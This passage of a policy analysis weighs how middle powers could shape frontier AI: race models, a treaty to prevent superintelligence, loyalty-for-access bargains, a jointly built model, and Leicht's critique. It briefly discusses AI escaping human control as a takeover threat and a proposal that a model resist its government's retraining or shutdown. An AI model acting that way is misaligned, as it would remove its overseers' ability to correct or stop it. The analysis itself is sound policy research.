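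If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a country needs less leverage because it can download a substitute. But influencing a few American companies would then do less to make AI safer, since many other developers could soon offer the same dangerous abilities.

The two variables interact. If cheap models are always four months behind the best ones, and capability on some measure doubles every seven months, the best models score about 1.5 times as high. If it doubles every three months, they score about 2.5 times as high. British testers found that Chinese open-weight models were fewer months behind in 2026 than in 2025, but the gap in ability may not have shrunk if progress also sped up.

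The matrix is mainly a guide to keeping access and prospering, not to changing how American developers test their models.

### A race that leaves middle powers to pick a patron

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, start from harsher assumptions in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that AI will automate the main steps of AI research. The country with the best AI would then also improve it fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it had overwhelming military power. They also assume that no international agreement prevents this.

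Under these assumptions, the superpowers race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The race can end with one superpower dominating the world, with a trailing power attacking while it still can, or with AI escaping human control and perhaps causing human extinction.

Middle powers can do little about this in the model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains "in a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to say exactly what would trigger an attack, and it would have no smaller step to try first.

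The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope for a good outcome. For the wager to pay off, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If each of these had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would have only a 24% chance of paying off.

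Chatham House recommends a similar choice to many middle powers, calling deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent route to control over their own AI. This advice is reasonable if a junior partner can renegotiate later, but in the Conjecture and ControlAI model it cannot, because a superpower with superintelligence no longer needs allies.

The model may understate suppliers' leverage, which depends on whether replacing them would take longer than the race. If the race lasts three years, a replacement supply chain that takes five to build would come too late. However, chips already in data centres would keep working, and a superpower with automated research might rebuild the supply chain faster than anyone has before.

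### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI also proposed a treaty through which middle powers could try to prevent superintelligence together. It has four main parts:

- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
- Penalties rise as a country goes further with dangerous AI research outside an inspection system. They begin with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
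- In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
- Members impose each penalty together, so that no single country takes all the retaliation.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. These thresholds are meant to produce a group large enough to pressure a superpower but small enough to form without one.

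The treaty would rely on an inspection system like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and monitor runs above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. In this version, the United States and China lead the coalition from the start, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

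The same group, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argues that an agreement can work without including every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers could not easily meet that condition, since Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American.

#### Who would have to join

The table uses rounded estimates for 2025.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
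|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| All of these | 34% | 27% | Yes |

The usual middle-power candidates easily reach the GDP threshold but have less than half the population they need. India alone could fill the population gap. Without India, the candidates would need roughly Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. Many of these governments want cheaper access to AI, which the treaty would restrict.

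Without India, either of the successful groups would fall back below 20% of world population, so an American government that wanted to break the treaty would have reason to make its first offer to India. The EU could also be slow to act, because its sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members.

#### Would members stay?

Suppose that stopping the race is worth *V* to a member and that its staying raises the chance of success by *s*. Staying costs it *C* in lost trade and retaliation, the United States offers it *B* to leave, and the other members would impose a penalty *F* if it did. It stays when

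*sV* + *F* > *C* + *B*.

Suppose, using invented figures in billions of dollars, that *V* is 500, *C* is 30 and *B* is 20. With no penalty, the member stays only if staying raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Few countries could expect to make that much difference. A penalty of 40 would lower the threshold to two points. A much greater fear of AI would also lower it. If the government valued success at 5,000, the threshold would be one point even with no penalty.

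The treaty would probably be most fragile soon after it took effect. A small coalition cannot punish a defector severely or put much pressure on a superpower. A large one can do both, but each member matters less to the outcome and has more reason to free ride. One of the treaty's designers has conceded that the United States could get members to leave one by one. The designer suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the treaty ultimately depends on governments taking the risk of extinction seriously.

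The designers hope that as more countries join, the superpowers' rivalry will eventually work in the treaty's favour. If China joined, for example, the United States would see both its rival and much of its export market inside the treaty, so it might join too. But it might instead conclude that it had to win the race quickly. China's interest is also uncertain. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, finds that officials have pushed back against the idea, while Chinese technology and policy specialists are sceptical but do not reject it outright.

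### Loyalty in exchange for access

An essay from the research group Forethought proposes a different way to use the superpowers' rivalry. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but that their lead over China is uncertain enough for the United States to need its allies. It recommends that middle powers support the American side and demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

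They would also need an alternative if Washington refused, and the only one in the essay is selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. In the meantime, they could host data centres, invest in AI companies and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive. A later, more extreme demand is for "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

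The second stage is a fallback in case middle powers lose their economic and military weight. They would demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways to reassure foreign governments worried by American AI, including a similar measure that would write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave.

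Forethought admits that this promise would be very hard to make binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the model, replace it or shut it down, which would mean handing military and political power to AI permanently. Foreign inspectors would also have to verify this. The essay suggests smaller demands that middle powers could make now, such as seeing the behaviour specifications of powerful models that the American government uses. Unlike most of the plan, this would be a change in a safety choice, and the United States would give up fairly little by granting it.

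The threat to turn to China is the weakest part, because few allies could make it convincingly. A government that openly prepared to switch might also lose the access it was trying to protect, as the American reaction to SK Telecom's suspected Chinese links suggests. If it did switch, it would speed up Chinese developers, whose safety practices it can influence even less.

### Building a frontier model together

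The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes that middle powers develop their own models instead of depending on either superpower's. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it about $20.6 billion. The middle powers would pool public supercomputers and five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. They would also share the cost of expert-labelled data and recruit researchers who now work abroad.

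The plan assumes that good research choices can make up for a smaller budget, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence. It also assumes that American companies will keep selling advanced chips to members. It expected the gigafactories by 2027, but the EU opened its tender for them only in July 2026.

Leicht thinks a serious attempt would cost far more, about $500 billion over four years. He argues that the low figures for Chinese training runs are misleading because they leave out the experiments and internal use of AI agents that a developer also needs. Such an attempt would require about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, compared with at least 500,000 in the five gigafactories.

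| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing and public supercomputers | 25 |
| Power supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

He admits that his estimates for chips and data centres could be off by a lot. He also allows $10 billion for staff, although 150 senior researchers at his stated pay would cost $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the $500 billion total. Spread over four years, that total is about 0.5% of the combined annual GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he considers most likely to join.

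Leicht expects the United States to try to block the chip sales. The coalition would then threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials, and memory too if South Korea joined. He calls this a "coercion shield" and thinks it could work because the coalition would be asking Washington only to let Nvidia keep selling. Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would also lobby for the coalition. But American offers might still tempt members to leave, and Leicht concludes that in practice "none of this will happen".

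A reply to Leicht by guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allies start with a cheaper step, pooling their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models before spending anything on building their own. guywj concedes that ASML alone has brought Europe little leverage, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. A coalition might also break up, as the larger project might, but it would lose much less money. If it held together, the same governments could then build a model.

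It is uncertain whether an allied frontier model would make American ones safer. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to give members more weight in negotiations and to attract researchers who want to work more responsibly, which would push other developers to compete on safety. Neither effect is certain, and another frontier developer could also speed up the race. In Leicht's version, the coalition would also have little leverage left to ask for safer American practices, because it would use its supply-chain leverage to protect its own chips.

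### Leicht's case against seeking influence

In January 2026, Leicht argued that AI safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. His essay gives three reasons.

First, Leicht thinks it does not work. The EU AI Act is the main attempt to do it through domestic law, and he describes the Act as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and too slow for the technology. He considers the safety chapter of its Code of Practice well made but doubts that the EU could enforce anything truly burdensome. He is also unsure that the chapter adds enough transparency beyond California's law to justify the effort. He thinks international agreements work even less well, because no American government would let other countries decide what it does about AI.

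Leicht expects this kind of influence to become even harder. A country can most easily use its market to change foreign products when few politicians are paying attention and mid-level officials can settle the details. European privacy law benefited from these conditions. AI is now a major political issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its technology companies.

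Second, he argues that the attempt provokes a backlash. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations of wanting to import European or international control. By announcing that they hoped to constrain the United States, advocates abroad also made Washington more suspicious of agreements it might otherwise have accepted.

Third, the attempt uses up credibility that advocates need at home, because they are asking a government to devote scarce leverage to a global benefit while its own economy and security are under pressure. Leicht acknowledges that some advocates consider preventing extinction a national interest, but says nobody has made much progress in persuading governments of this. He is especially critical of the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty, which he calls honest about what success would require but "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps".

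He wants advocates to help middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse, protect their economies and avoid conflicts that AI might set off. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

### Have events since June answered him?

The claim that outside influence does not work now looks too broad. British testing and the Seoul deadline had already influenced developers somewhat before Leicht wrote. The Commission also received early notice of the summer's escapes, and California's law probably did not require such notice. This partly answers Leicht's doubt about what European rules add.

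His narrower claim, that the EU will not impose anything burdensome, has held so far. No developer is known to have made an expensive change because of European enforcement. The White House also interrupted British testing in September, which supports his view that Washington will put its own control first. Schwab and colleagues discuss his argument but think middle powers can do more than he suggests, by closing gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty and by building the practical systems that international agreements need.

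Rising public attention brought American opposition to new international bodies, as Leicht expected, but it also led the American government to demand safety measures from its own developers. Foreign requests for similar measures are now closer to American policy than they were in January, so Washington would give up less by agreeing to them.

There is little evidence for the backlash. The American tariff threats and entry bans were not about frontier AI, and Washington's objections to international AI bodies also reflect its rivalry with China. None of this shows that safety work in Europe made American officials less willing to regulate AI. Testimony from officials or legislators who had changed their position for that reason would be better evidence.

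Of Leicht's points, the one about credibility at home has the most mixed support. After the cut-off, governments put access and their own AI industries first, much as he would have predicted. But the British and Nordic initiatives of the autumn show that AI safety did not become a fringe cause. The summer's break-ins also made it easier to present unsafe American models as a direct threat to other countries. The leaders behind these initiatives have gained attention by speaking about safety, but none has tested whether voters would accept trade losses or American retaliation for the sake of it.

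Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he thinks using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal. He says that middle powers might affect development again once they are stronger. Forethought gives the opposite advice about timing, because it expects middle powers' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that the gap between middle and great powers may grow. If it does, a government that waits to become stronger may have less to bargain with.
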